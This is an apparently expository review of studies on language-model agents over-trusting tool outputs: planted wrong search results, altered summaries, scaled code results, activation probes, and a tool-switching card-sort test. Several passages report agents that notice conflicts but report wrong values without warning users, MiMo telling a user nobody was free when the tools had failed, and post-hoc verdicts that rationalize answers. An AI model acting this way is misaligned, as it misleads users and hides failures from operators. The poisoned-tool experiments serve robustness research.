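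Agents used the first tool, web search, to answer 418 factual questions. Another language model rewrote the real search results to support a wrong answer. The wrong answer was a real value that was once correct or easy to confuse with the right one (Olaf Scholz as the current German chancellor), an invented name or absurd number ("Teslan Fengrave"), or the answer to an unrelated question ("11").

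The second tool was a sub-agent, another language model that the agent asked to summarize papers and novels. The researchers either replaced a main claim in the summary with a false one or added a false claim and kept the rest. For example, one altered summary described the paper that introduced the Transformer, a neural network built on an attention mechanism, as introducing a network built on convolution.

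The third tool ran Python code for 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in its output by a factor, which was between 1.01 and 2 in one condition and between about 2 and 101 in a second. They also reversed the sign in half of the problems.

Yang and colleagues report two measures. The *adoption rate* is the share of runs with a wrong tool output in which the agent carries that output into its final answer. The *override rate* is the adoption rate on questions that the agent answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

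| Tool | Planted error | Mean adoption rate | Mean override rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web search | Real but wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Web search | Invented name or absurd number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Web search | Answer to another question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent | Main claim replaced | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | False claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code executor | Off by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
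| Code executor | Off by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

In search, agents adopted a plausible wrong answer more than five times as often as an answer of the wrong kind. Plausibility mattered less with code, where agents still adopted results that were several times too large or too small in about a quarter of runs.

No model resisted errors from all three tools. Gemini 3.7 Flash came closest. Its override rates for the plausible errors were 21% in search, 23% with the sub-agent and 7% with code. GPT-5.4 nano had the highest override rates in search (76%) and code (60%), although it solves 94% of the arithmetic problems on its own. Resistance to one tool's errors did not carry over to another's. Muse Glimmer 30B accepted a wrong calculation only 5% of the time but gave up a correct answer after 59% of misleading searches. Larger models were generally more resistant, though not with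 every tool. Two Qwen models adopted fewer plausible errors from every tool when they reasoned before answering.

Yang and colleagues also ran a smaller search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 to see whether stronger models behave differently. It used 90 questions with one attempt each. Adoption rates were between 49% and 59%, and override rates between 33% and 40%. These models did better than the main group's average but worse than Gemini 3.7 Flash. The samples are small, and the 95% interval for Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 14% to 55%. The results may also not apply to the newest agents, because the test included no model as recent as Claude Opus 5.5, which made almost no errors in Shao and colleagues' test with copied reports.

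Agents made more mistakes when they had to combine tools. In 54 tasks, six models had to look up a literary fact and then use it in a calculation. They got more than 98% right when the tools returned correct outputs. When both tools returned plausible errors, accuracy fell to 20% with search and 26% with the sub-agent.

### Known facts, changing facts and hard sums

Agents relied on search more for facts that change often, as they should. The adoption rate for plausible wrong answers was 60% for facts that never change, 66% for facts that change slowly and 77% for facts that change fast. But the override rate stayed between 54% and 56% in all three groups. Without search, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth. When given altered search results, several answered Albert II, a monkey that American scientists launched on a rocket in 1949.

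With the sub-agent, models adopted the altered claim least often for papers they could have seen in training (24%) and most often for papers published after their training ended (55%). These rates understate how much the models deferred, because a model can also leave the altered claim out of its own summary. Even when the summary they received was correct, six of the models reproduced its key claim only 68% of the time, while their adoption rate for altered claims averaged 39%.

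In the arithmetic problems, the adoption rate rose from 13% for addition to 57% for logarithms. A wrong sign helped agents notice the error. They adopted 56% of the plausible errors that kept the correct sign and 15% of those that reversed it.

The source of a wrong number mattered even more. In a test with six models, agents adopted 40% of the wrong results when the code executor returned them, but only 2% when the user stated the same numbers. The override rates were 39% and 0.2%, respectively. For search and the sub-agent, it made little difference whether the tool or the user supplied the material.

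Agents that defer to a code executor simply because it is a tool would produce this contrast, but so would agents that weight sources by their usual reliability, because a code executor normally makes far fewer arithmetic mistakes than a user. The instructions also told agents to "use the tool to solve the problem", which may explain some of the adoption. Yang and colleagues note that the conditions also differed in tool access and the structure of the exchange.

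### How much of this is over-trust?

An agent that knows little about a question should usually accept the output of a normally reliable tool, but the adoption rate counts every such case against the agent. The rate also counts wrong answers the agent would have given anyway. Many of the planted search answers had once been true, so an agent with old training data might have named Olaf Scholz before it searched. The override rate leaves out questions on which the agent's own answer was wrong, which makes it better evidence of over-trust.

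Even a high override rate can be reasonable, because the agent doesn't know which of its answers are right. Yang and colleagues report their highest rate in a test with 60 multiple-choice questions about long texts. The agents had not read the texts but received a report from a sub-agent that had, and a false sentence in the report overrode 92% of their correct answers. Without the report, the agents were right 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. Guessing alone would give the right answer in at least two of three attempts on 16% of such questions, so some of the agents' correct answers were probably luck. With accurate reports, the agents were right 99% of the time, and an agent that expects reports of that quality should follow them.

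The search experiment has a different problem. Each question had one fixed wrong answer, and the rewritten results supported it whatever the agent searched for. The researchers removed the correct answer wherever they detected it but kept the original web domains. An agent that searched again with different words could therefore find the same false answer on several seemingly independent sites.

That looks like strong corroboration to a Bayesian agent. Suppose an agent is 95% sure of its answer and gives the planted answer the remaining 5%. It believes that each site is right 90% of the time and that any wrong site would give the planted answer. One contrary site raises the planted answer's probability to 32%, and a second, if its errors are independent, raises it to 81%. An agent that then changes its answer has weighed the evidence correctly on its own assumptions. Its mistake is to treat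 the sites as independent, and Bara's result implies that an agent generally can't detect this mistake from the reports alone. The search figures show what agents do when every source they can reach gives the same false answer. That can easily happen when one index or database supplies all the results, but it is a harder test than a single wrong page. In Wu and colleagues' 2024 data, GPT-4o gave up correct answers 58% of the time when it saw only the altered document, and 38% of the time when four related documents were added.

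The code executor's factor also stayed the same for each problem, so recalculating gave the same wrong result. If an agent trusts Python far more than its own arithmetic, accepting a plausible result is reasonable, even for a model that is right 94% of the time. But the fault was easy to expose because the tool altered every number it printed. An agent could have found the factor by telling the tool to print 1.

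Some of the accepted results were also impossible. A positive number raised to a power can't be negative, so an agent should reject a negative result however much it trusts Python. About half of the wrong outputs in the exponentiation runs were negative, and DeepSeek V4 Flash adopted the wrong output in 78% of those runs, so it apparently accepted more than half of the impossible results. This is stronger evidence of over-trust than the higher percentages from search.

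*When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) offers more direct evidence, because it compares the support for a model's own answer with the support to expect from the tool. Tool outputs corrected weak beliefs but also overwrote strong correct ones, and the damage was concentrated where the model's own answer already had the better support. A Bayesian agent would keep its answer in those cases. (Agents also often voice doubts about an output and then use it anyway.)

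### When a tool is worse than no tool

Yang and colleagues compared correct outputs with wrong ones, but for an operator deciding whether to disconnect a doubtful tool, the useful comparison is between wrong outputs and none. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) kept an agent's instructions, available actions and step limit the same and varied only whether its tool calls returned the real evidence, misleading material or no evidence.

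The main tasks were HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages, and FEVER, in which the agent judges whether a claim is true. In the misleading condition, searches returned paragraphs from the wrong pages. A small pilot also tested a calculator that was off by about 10%. HotpotQA scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers. The last column applies Kawada and Kellis's threshold to these scores. If the tool is either entirely honest or entirely misleading on each question, it helps the agent only when it is honest on more than this share of questions.

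| Task and model | Real evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence | Break-even share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 7% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 44% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 79% |
| FEVER, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 | 61% |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5 7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 77% |
| Calculator, Qwen2.5 7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 55% |

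Misleading evidence was worse than no evidence in every row. How often a search tool must be accurate to be worth using depends heavily on how well the model answers without it. Llama can answer almost none of the HotpotQA questions alone, so it should keep searching even if the tool returns accurate results only a tenth of the time. GPT-4o can answer many of them alone, but it loses nearly all of that ability when the search results are misleading.

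The low scores are not all due to agents adopting false answers, since the wrong paragraphs didn't necessarily suggest one. GPT-4o used 7.8 of its 8 permitted steps on average, which suggests it kept looking for evidence it never found. On FEVER, both models scored well below chance, so they probably often gave no verdict or answered that the evidence was insufficient. The calculator pilot did give agents definite wrong values, but it covered only 100 problems and one small model. Apart from GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, all the models in the study have eight billion parameters or fewer.

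### Copying a tool that is usually better

*When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) reports the highest rates of deference. Its agents assigned scientific papers to one of 40 subject categories with help from a graph neural network, a model that classifies an item using both its own content and the items it is linked to, here by citations. Nobody had tampered with the tool, but it wasn't very accurate. With Qwen2.5 7B, the agent's final answer matched the tool's between 97.6% and 99.2% of the time. Agreement averaged 60% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version and 97% for the 3-billion-parameter version, so stronger models in this family deferred more.

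The title calls this deferring blindly, and some evidence supports that description. The agent could also ask the tool for an anomaly score, which its instructions described as a sign that the prediction was probably wrong. In 83% of cases, the agent made a single call and never looked at the score.

But copying was a good policy for this agent, because the tool was more accurate than the agent alone. Wang and Vemuri divided the papers into three groups by how often linked papers shared a category. The tool was right on 30%, 44% and 71% of papers in these groups, while the agent without any tool was right on 16%, 20% and 42%. Choosing perfectly among the tool's answer, the agent's own and a simple lookup of neighboring papers' categories would have added 12 to 22 points. However, the agent with the graph tool didn't have access to that lookup, and choosing perfectly requires knowing the correct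 answers. A selector trained to choose among the three options scored 49.6%, compared with 48.1% for the agent that copied.

Models from other families deferred much less and were less accurate as a result. Mistral 7B agreed with the tool 53% of the time and was right on 32% of papers, and OLMo 2 7B agreed 60% of the time and was right on 36%. The tool alone was right on 49%. The study is therefore good evidence that some small models copy a tool almost completely, but only weak evidence that copying less would make them more accurate. Copying would hurt their accuracy if the tool silently became less reliable.

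### One wrong output or a lasting fault

The largest losses came in experiments where the fault lasted for the whole task. Agents recover much better from a single error. Zhang and colleagues also tested a condition in which the first search returned a misleading page and later searches worked normally. Qwen2.5 7B scored 39.1 on HotpotQA in this condition, compared with 44.8 when it had real evidence throughout and 22.3 when it had none.

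*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, supports this with 3,175 runs. The researchers took runs in which an agent had answered a HotpotQA question correctly, replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue with working tools. The agents still reached the right answer in 87.5% of the runs. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94–98% of cases, depending on the condition, and Llama 3.3 70B in 71–78%. These rates may be somewhat high because the agents had already answered every question correctly with working tools. In 54.8% of the runs, the agent recovered without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. Agents often noticed missing or plainly irrelevant evidence, but they usually missed wrong evidence that was fluently written. An operator who reads only the final answers would rarely learn from such recoveries that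 the tool had failed.

Errors that tools make on their own may also do less harm than planted ones. *ToolGate* (2026) examined an agent that answers questions about images and calls tools to inspect them. In 309 cases, the tool's output was wrong but the agent would have answered correctly just before the call. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of these cases (13.9%). That is far below the 56% override rate for plausible errors in search, but the two figures are hard to compare because an image agent can still see the picture, and an error that wasn't planted may concern a detail that doesn't affect the answer.

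A tool that has silently changed is more like the lasting fault. *Sell Me This Stock* replayed 23-turn financial advice conversations with eight models, once with correct market data and once with manipulated data. Given the manipulated data, the agents recommended stocks that didn't match the customer's stated risk tolerance in 65–99% of turns. The usual quality scores barely changed, because they measure whether a recommendation is relevant, not whether it is too risky.

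## Why do agents use outputs they have reason to doubt?

Suppose the building firm's price tool misplaces a decimal point and returns 8.90 euros for the drill. The agent will quote that price unless it notices that the price is odd, concludes that it is wrong, and changes its answer accordingly. An agent that doesn't notice the odd price needs better checks, but these may not help one that remarks in its reasoning that 8.90 euros looks too low and quotes the price anyway.

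### Noticing a wrong value

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks, such as managing files or booking travel, across 1,920 trials. In most trials, one tool call went wrong. Some calls failed loudly, with a timeout, a missing tool or a rejected parameter. Others appeared to succeed but returned a number that was off by 20–60%, a list with an item missing or a field with the wrong content. A separate language model, which didn't know whether anything had gone wrong, read the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

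Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of the loud failures and 58.8% of the quiet ones. Their reporting rates for the three kinds of loud failure were within a percentage point of each other, even though the three kinds call for different responses, so agents seem to react mainly to the error message itself. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool call had succeeded.

The false alarms make an agent's complaint weak evidence. A complaint is only 2.2 times as likely after a quiet failure as after a correct output (0.588/0.268). If a tool is wrong on one call in twenty, a complaint raises the probability of an error from 5% to 10%, and the absence of one lowers it to 3%. An agent that ignored all its complaints about such a tool would usually be right. But if the tool's reliability has silently dropped to 0.5, a complaint is correct 69% of the time.

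Three of the six models were reasoning versions of the other three. The reasoning versions noticed failures 9.3 percentage points less often, but they changed their next action 10.4 points more often and recovered from faults about equally often. Part of the gap in noticing may be an artifact, because the experiment counted an error as missed if the agent noticed it but didn't mention it. Telling one pair of models to check briefly whether each result was as expected did not improve detection of quiet failures, which went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Sun and colleagues had found that a short warning helped, but their models judged one output at a time rather than working through a longer task.

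Noticing a fault was only weakly linked to recovery, but recovery in the experiment meant leaving the files, bookings and accounts in the same state as a run without a fault. An agent that told the user a wrong price without writing it anywhere would have counted as recovered, so this measure is a poor test of whether noticing leads to better answers.

### Doubts that never reach the user

Yang and colleagues looked for doubts in runs where the agent had carried a wrong tool output into its final answer. They had the full reasoning of two Qwen models but only the providers' summaries for GPT and Gemini models. Another language model marked whether the reasoning contained the correct value and whether it mentioned a conflict, meaning any statement that a tool output was suspicious or inconsistent.

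| Model | Tool | Runs with readable reasoning | Mentioned a conflict | Mentioned the correct value | Warned the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | Web search | 731 | 49.9% | 17.6% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | Code executor | 355 | 87.9% | 73.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | Web search | 670 | 59.3% | 28.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | Code executor | 173 | 96.0% | 64.2% | 6.9% |
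| GPT-5.4 mini | Web search | 418 | 14.6% | 8.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Code executor | 368 | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0% |

In 259 of its 355 runs with the code executor, the smaller Qwen model had the right number in its reasoning but reported the wrong one, and it never warned the user. The low figures for GPT-5.4 mini are hard to interpret because a summary can leave out doubts the model expressed.

The table covers only runs in which the model adopted the wrong output. The larger Qwen model adopted 19% of the code executor's plausible errors, so in many other runs its doubts may well have led to the right answer. This selection doesn't weaken the evidence on warnings, since a warning matters most when the answer is wrong. Across all 14 models, 4.2% of the final answers containing a wrong output from search or code came with a warning. Muse Glimmer 30B gave most of those warnings, and it warned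 in about half of the search runs where its answer contained a wrong output. Without that model, the share was 1.5%.

Agents also tended to make more tool calls when the outputs were wrong, especially with the code executor, which suggests suspicion even where there is no readable reasoning. Yang and colleagues then recorded the activations of three open models, the numbers each model computes internally, just after the first tool output. For each model, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell correct outputs from wrong ones, using only runs in which the model went on to accept the output. In all three models, the probe ranked a correct output above a wrong one at least 99% of the time.

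The probe result shows only that the models' activations differed between correct and incorrect outputs, not that the models knew which outputs were wrong. The probes were trained on labeled examples, which the models did not have. Multiplying every printed number by an arbitrary factor can also produce numbers of unusual size or with extra decimal places, so the probes may have partly relied on format.

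An agent that expresses doubt may not act on it. Zhang and colleagues compared real, misleading and absent evidence, and counted hedging words in the agent's first step. More hedging and longer first thoughts were associated with failure, not recovery. Some of this is to be expected, because misleading search results cause both hedging and wrong answers, and hard questions probably do too. The agents may have been right to hedge, but hedging didn't keep them from failing.

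### How a proposed answer shifts the model's own

Kawada and Kellis offer the most detailed account of what happens between a model seeing an output and answering. They ran more than ten million trials on twelve open models with up to 70 billion parameters. They first read the model's *prior* directly from the model. The prior is the probability it gives each possible answer before it sees any evidence. They then showed the model a proposed answer, either as a tool output or in a user's message, and read the probabilities again.

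In their model, the new log-odds of the proposed answer against any rival are

prior weight × old log-odds + tilt

The tilt is the push toward the proposed answer. A Bayesian agent has a prior weight of 1 and a tilt equal to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. An agent with a prior weight of 0 ignores its prior opinion.

To measure the prior weight, Kawada and Kellis proposed several different wrong answers to the same arithmetic problem. A Bayesian who favored one wrong answer over another by some margin beforehand would keep all of that margin afterwards. The nine models they tested on arithmetic kept between 0.20 and 0.65 of it.

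The four-option example shows what this does. The agent gives A a probability of 0.7 and B, C and D 0.1 each, and the tool returns B. Assume that the tilt is exactly right for the tool's reliability, so that only the prior weight is off:

| Prior weight | Probability of B if the tool's reliability is 0.9 | Probability of B if it is 0.4 | Reliability at which the answer changes to B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
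| 1 (Bayesian) | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

An agent with a prior weight of 0.4 gives up the answer it initially thought most likely for one from a tool that is right only 43% of the time. It estimates the tool's reliability correctly, but relies on the tool too much because it gives too little weight to what it already knew.

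The measured tilts were also large, between 7 and 36. A tilt of 10 would be appropriate for a tool with a reliability of 0.95 whose errors are spread evenly over a thousand values. A tilt of 36 multiplies the odds by about four quadrillion, which is hard to justify for any tool.

Where the answer came from affected both terms. In all nine models, the prior weight was lower when a tool returned the answer (0.00 to 0.44) than when a user stated it (0.30 to 0.85). The tool's name had little effect, but models adopted a wrong answer a median of about 18 percentage points more often when the user wrote that a calculator had shown it than when the user wrote only that they believed it. The models were therefore responding to a claim about the source that anyone able to write into the conversation could make.

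Models still give their own priors some weight, so they are most easily misled by the mistakes they tend to make themselves. Gemma 4 31B accepted 6% of wrong answers in a comparison set, but 65% when the proposed answer was its own most common error on that problem. Tests that plant arbitrary wrong values may therefore understate the danger of a tool that fails in the same way as the agent.

A second output changes the probabilities that resulted from the first. If each output reduces the weight of everything before it to 0.4, the agent's original opinion has a weight of 0.064 after three outputs. The experiments with two outputs broadly fit this pattern. A second output that agreed with the first added less than the first had, and later outputs counted for more than earlier ones. Models largely discounted exact repeats, as they should.

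The formula is an approximation because it assumes that an output pushes only the answer it proposes. In the experiments, some of the push went to other answers, including the correct one.

### The same tool can help and harm

Kawada and Kellis also measured their reliability threshold for each model. On problems that the models almost never solved, seeing a wrong answer close to the right one raised their accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%, presumably because it gave them a rough idea of the size of the result. On problems that they solved 76% of the time, similar wrong answers cut their accuracy to 22%.

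In every model, the threshold ranged from below zero, where even a tool that was always slightly wrong would help, to at least 0.95. For some models, the threshold exceeded 1 on problems they usually solved, so they did worse even after seeing a correct answer. A Bayesian agent would not do this, because it could ignore the tool.

Yet deference was not a bad policy overall. For a tool with a reliability of 0.8, Kawada and Kellis found that always consulting it lowered accuracy by at most 9.5 percentage points relative to an ideal rule that consults it only where it helps, while never consulting it lowered accuracy by 18 to 35 points.

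### Adopting answers they had rejected

The paper's most striking result concerns logic puzzles in which a solution must satisfy many conditions on a set of true-or-false variables. Finding a solution can be hard, but checking one only requires going through the conditions. Kawada and Kellis asked twelve models to judge faulty solutions and, in separate trials, to solve the same puzzles after a tool or user had proposed those solutions.

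When the models could write out their working, eleven of the twelve rejected 90–100% of the faulty solutions, but all twelve then adopted 93–100% of the solutions they had rejected. Qwen3 32B rejected every faulty solution and then adopted them all. In physics and biology problems, adoption after rejection ranged from 42% to 99% and exceeded 80% in 13 of the 18 model-task combinations where it could be measured well.

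Kawada and Kellis conclude that a model can know an answer is wrong without that knowledge controlling what it does. But the model rejected the proposed solution in a separate conversation. When it solved the puzzle, it had no record of that verdict and may not have checked the solution. In the science tasks, ten of the twelve models typically wrote no more than 33 tokens of working before answering, out of a possible 4,096. When they had to judge a puzzle solution in one word, ten of the models did no better than chance at telling valid solutions from faulty ones.

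Gemma 4 31B, the exception, supports this reading. Within two of the science tasks, it adopted 45% of wrong answers in the third of trials with the least written working and 21% in the third with the most. When it had to answer without working, it adopted 93%. The puzzles therefore mainly show that models skip a check they could have done. The Qwen runs with the code executor are better evidence of a model setting aside its own result, because in those runs the correct value appeared in the reasoning before the wrong answer.

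### Looking inside the network

Experiments that alter a model's activations can test whether information inside it affects the answer. Kawada and Kellis first traced how a proposed number reaches the answer. They copied activations from a run with one proposed answer into a run with another. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, copying changed the answer most at the position of the proposed number. About 79% of the way through the network, copying at the position where the model writes its answer began to have a larger effect. Qwen3 8B showed the same shift at 81%. Llama's acceptance rate fell from 86% to 33% when the text attributed the number to an unrelated problem, so it wasn't just repeating any number in its context.

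They then looked for the last-digit check. A probe could tell from the activations whether a proposed answer had the right last digit, with 84% accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B and 75% for Gemma 4 E4B. Yet when the researchers pushed the activations along the direction that separated the two cases, Gemma's acceptance rate rose from 37% to 53% and Llama's answers hardly changed. Llama apparently represents the distinction at least as clearly as Gemma but doesn't use it. (It is also possible that Llama uses the last digit through some other direction.)

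A further experiment suggests that asking an agent afterwards whether a tool was right may reveal little more than whether it used the output. The researchers divided Llama's activations into a part that corresponds to words the model might produce and a remainder, then replaced one part at a time with its counterpart from a run with a different answer. Replacing the word-like part changed nothing, while replacing the remainder reduced the wrong answers Llama accepted from 28 of 60 to none. When asked before it answered, Llama called the proposed value correct in 58 of the 60 cases, whichever part they had replaced. When asked afterwards, it called all 60 incorrect if the replacement had changed its answers, so its verdict followed the answer it had just given.

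This evidence is more limited than the behavioral results. The experiment that divided the activations into two parts used 60 problems and two eight-billion-parameter models. Its result also depends on how the activations are divided. With another common method, the part built from interpretable features carried 75% of the effect. The experiment is stronger evidence that stated verdicts can be rationalizations than that the real decision lies in a part of the network the model can't put into words.

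### Confidence depends on the kind of tool

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, measured how sure a model is of its wrong answers. They tested Qwen2.5 3B without tools, with a tool, and after reinforcement learning had trained it to use the tool. To make the settings comparable, they averaged its stated confidence over only the questions it got wrong in all three.

| Questions | Tool | No tool | With tool | With tool, after training |
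| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions (general knowledge) | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA (several facts needed) | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Code interpreter | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Using search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while using a code interpreter made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the noise in search results and the exact feedback from code. Noise alone seems an odd reason for greater confidence. A simpler explanation is that a search nearly always returns some text that appears to support an answer, whereas a program can crash or print an obviously wrong result.

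The interpreter in this study worked properly, so we can't assume that confidence would also drop with one that had silently changed. A changed interpreter would still run without errors, and its output would seem to confirm the wrong answer. Even after training, the model's average confidence was 0.890 on mathematics answers that were all wrong. The comparison also used only one small model.

### Training, skipped checks or good sense?

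One explanation is that training teaches models to use whatever their tools return. If the tools used in training nearly always work, copying their outputs earns more reward than questioning them. The rise in confidence after search training fits this explanation, as do differences between models of the same size. On word problems, Llama 3.1 70B adopted a proposed answer 1.7 times for every time it gave its own, while the later Llama 3.3 70B did so 1.1 times. The later model also responded much more to a wrong last digit in tool outputs. Size alone therefore doesn't determine how much a model defers, but none of these studies traced deference to particular training data. Learning to use tools also doesn't always increase trust, since training with the code interpreter lowered the model's confidence in its mistakes.

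Another explanation is that models check too little, or that their checks have too little influence on the answer. The short working in Kawada and Kellis's experiments suggests too little checking, while the Qwen reasoning and the Llama activations suggest that the checks have too little influence.

The remaining possibility is that agents defer because they should. Suppose an agent does a calculation itself, gets a different result from Python, and knows that its own calculations are right 88% of the time. If it believes that Python is right 999 times in 1,000, the odds are about 136 to 1 that Python is right this time (0.999 × 0.12 against 0.001 × 0.88). Reporting Python's number is then sensible, even if the agent's own number is correct. But the agent could redo the calculation by another method. If it gets its own number again, and two independent mistakes would give the same wrong number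 only 1 time in 100, the odds become about 5 to 1 in the agent's favor. A belief in Python's accuracy can therefore justify deferring to it at first, but not skipping a second calculation when the answer matters.

Trust in a tool can't by itself explain a prior weight below 1, because a Bayesian agent that trusts a tool more increases the tilt without changing the prior weight. The one good reason to discount a prior is that the model's own probabilities are too extreme, and they often were. On at least 77% of the arithmetic problems that a model solved only some of the time, it had given its most common wrong answer a higher probability than the correct one, typically by a factor of 18 or more. But overconfidence would call for the same discount whether a tool or a user proposed the answer. All nine models discounted their own opinion more when a tool, rather than a user, proposed the answer,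 and neither Bayes' rule nor poor calibration explains that difference.

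## Do agents adapt when a tool's reliability changes during a session?

Most of the experiments so far used tools that were faulty from the first call. A silent change is harder to handle in one respect, because the agent has already seen the tool work, perhaps dozens of times.

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which dates from the 1940s, is a standard psychological test of how people cope with unannounced changes. A person sorts cards that differ in the color, shape and number of their symbols, and the examiner says only whether each card was sorted correctly. After a run of correct cards, the examiner changes the rule without warning, for example from color to shape. If the person goes on sorting by color, the resulting mistakes are called perseverative errors. Language models make them too. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025),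 the models' perseverative errors outnumbered all other errors in every variant of the test.

### Card sorting with tools

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) turns the card test into a test of tool choice. The agents ran in a harness, the program that gives a language model its tools and keeps the history of the session. In each of the main version's 90 turns, a simulated user asked for help scheduling a meeting. The agent had to find a free slot, consult supporting tools such as a time-zone comparison, and draft an email. It could look up slots with any of 15 tools, which took the same arguments and did the same job under different names. The tools formed three groups of five. Only one group worked at a time, and the other two returned a failure with no details.

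Group A worked for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. After turn 40, Ye continued the session in three copies. Group A worked again in one copy, group C worked for the first time in another, and group B kept working in the third, which served as a control. After turn 65, Ye split each of the first two copies in the same way. The tools' descriptions didn't change, and nobody told the agent about the shifts. Each model went through 16 such sessions, with the tools listed in varying order.

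Ye's main score, set-shifting accuracy, is the share of lookup calls that go to the working group, multiplied across all periods since the first shift. An agent with shares of 0.8 and 0.5 therefore scores 0.40. Assuming one successful lookup per turn, even an ideal agent would average only about 0.87, because it needs a failed call or two to find each new group. Ye also measured completion, the percentage of turns in which the agent called at least one working lookup tool and every required supporting tool, without taking a forbidden action such as sending the email.

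| Model | Completion, B keeps working | Completion, A works again | Completion, C starts working | Completion, C works for 25 more turns | Share of lookup calls to C when it starts working |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% | 90% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% | 68% | 40% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% | 68% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% | 49% | 23% |

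All four models had the most trouble with the group that had never worked before. More time hardly helped. DeepSeek completed 66% of the first 25 turns in which only group C worked and 68% of the next 25. Agents usually settled into a routine within a few turns of a shift and then kept it, whether or not it worked.

DeepSeek tended to commit to one group. By turn 40, it was sending at least 80% of its lookups to group B in 12 of the 16 sessions. When it later failed to call the working group in those sessions, it always went back to B, which is the classic perseverative error. In another session, it settled on group A at the start and was still calling it at turn 41, although A had stopped working after turn 15. DeepSeek noted in its reasoning that the lookups had failed, then took a meeting time from the time-zone tool's output and drafted the email.

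MiMo handled the same shift differently in a sample session. It made eight lookup calls to groups A and B, never tried C, and took the failures to mean that nobody was free that morning. It then drafted an email asking for other days. The lookups had failed because the tool was broken, so MiMo told the user something plausible but false despite the obvious errors.

GPT-5.5 usually called the working group along with one or both of the others, so it completed 87% of the turns even though only a quarter of its lookups went to the right group. Claude Opus 4.8, which Ye tested in six sessions, also called several groups when C started working and completed 99% of the turns. When A started working again, it sent 97% of its lookups to A. The test did not penalize extra calls, so calling every group was a reasonable precaution, and an agent could perform well despite low set-shifting accuracy. This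 approach might not be reasonable with tools that charge per call or respond slowly.

The patterns don't seem to depend on the harness. In a second harness, with four sessions per model, DeepSeek again missed the working group in about three-quarters of turns after each of the first two shifts. Vague error messages don't explain the patterns either. Ye reran one sequence of shifts with an error message that the tool was temporarily unavailable. GPT-5.5's accuracy went from 0.06 to 0.05, and two of DeepSeek's four sessions still scored close to zero. The samples were tiny, though, and the word "temporarily" gives an agent some reason to try the tool again.

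### Rival tools and an instruction to switch

The way tools are described strongly affects how many of them an agent calls. Ye tested this with two other sets of tools, one for diagnosing software incidents and one for cloud storage. One version described the groups of tools as complementary, each showing a different part of the same service, while the other described them as rival providers that could all do the same task. Agents called fewer groups per turn in the rival version in 53 of 64 matched pairs of sessions. GPT-5.5 went from calling all five storage groups per turn to calling an average of 1.15, and its set-shifting accuracy rose from 0 to 0.28.

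Agents in the complementary version were told "you need all of them" about the groups, so those that called every group were following instructions. The near-zero scores in that version are weak evidence of poor adaptation. In the rival version, committing to a group helped only if it was the right one. On the storage tools, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cut its calls almost as sharply as GPT-5.5 did, but it mostly chose groups that didn't work and reached an accuracy of only 0.04.

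Ye then added instructions for the scheduling agents to reuse the tool that had succeeded most recently, "switch immediately to a different tool group the moment it fails", and avoid mixing groups within a turn.

| Model | Set-shifting accuracy, usual instructions | With the policy | Turns that missed group C when only C worked, usual instructions | With the policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
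| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% | 52% |

GPT-5.5's score of 0.86 is practically as good as the ideal agent's. It already found the working group in most turns, so much of its gain comes from dropping redundant calls, which the policy forbids. DeepSeek's improvement is more impressive because its usual problem was missing the working group altogether. In one session with the policy, it tried B, A and C on turn 41, found that C worked, and called only C from then on. So both models were able to adapt but didn't do so by default.

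The policy barely helped the two weaker models. Ye suggests that they may need training or outside control instead, and notes that the policy's benefit tended to increase with general capability. This relationship is plausible, but four models are too few to establish it, and none of them is among the newest.

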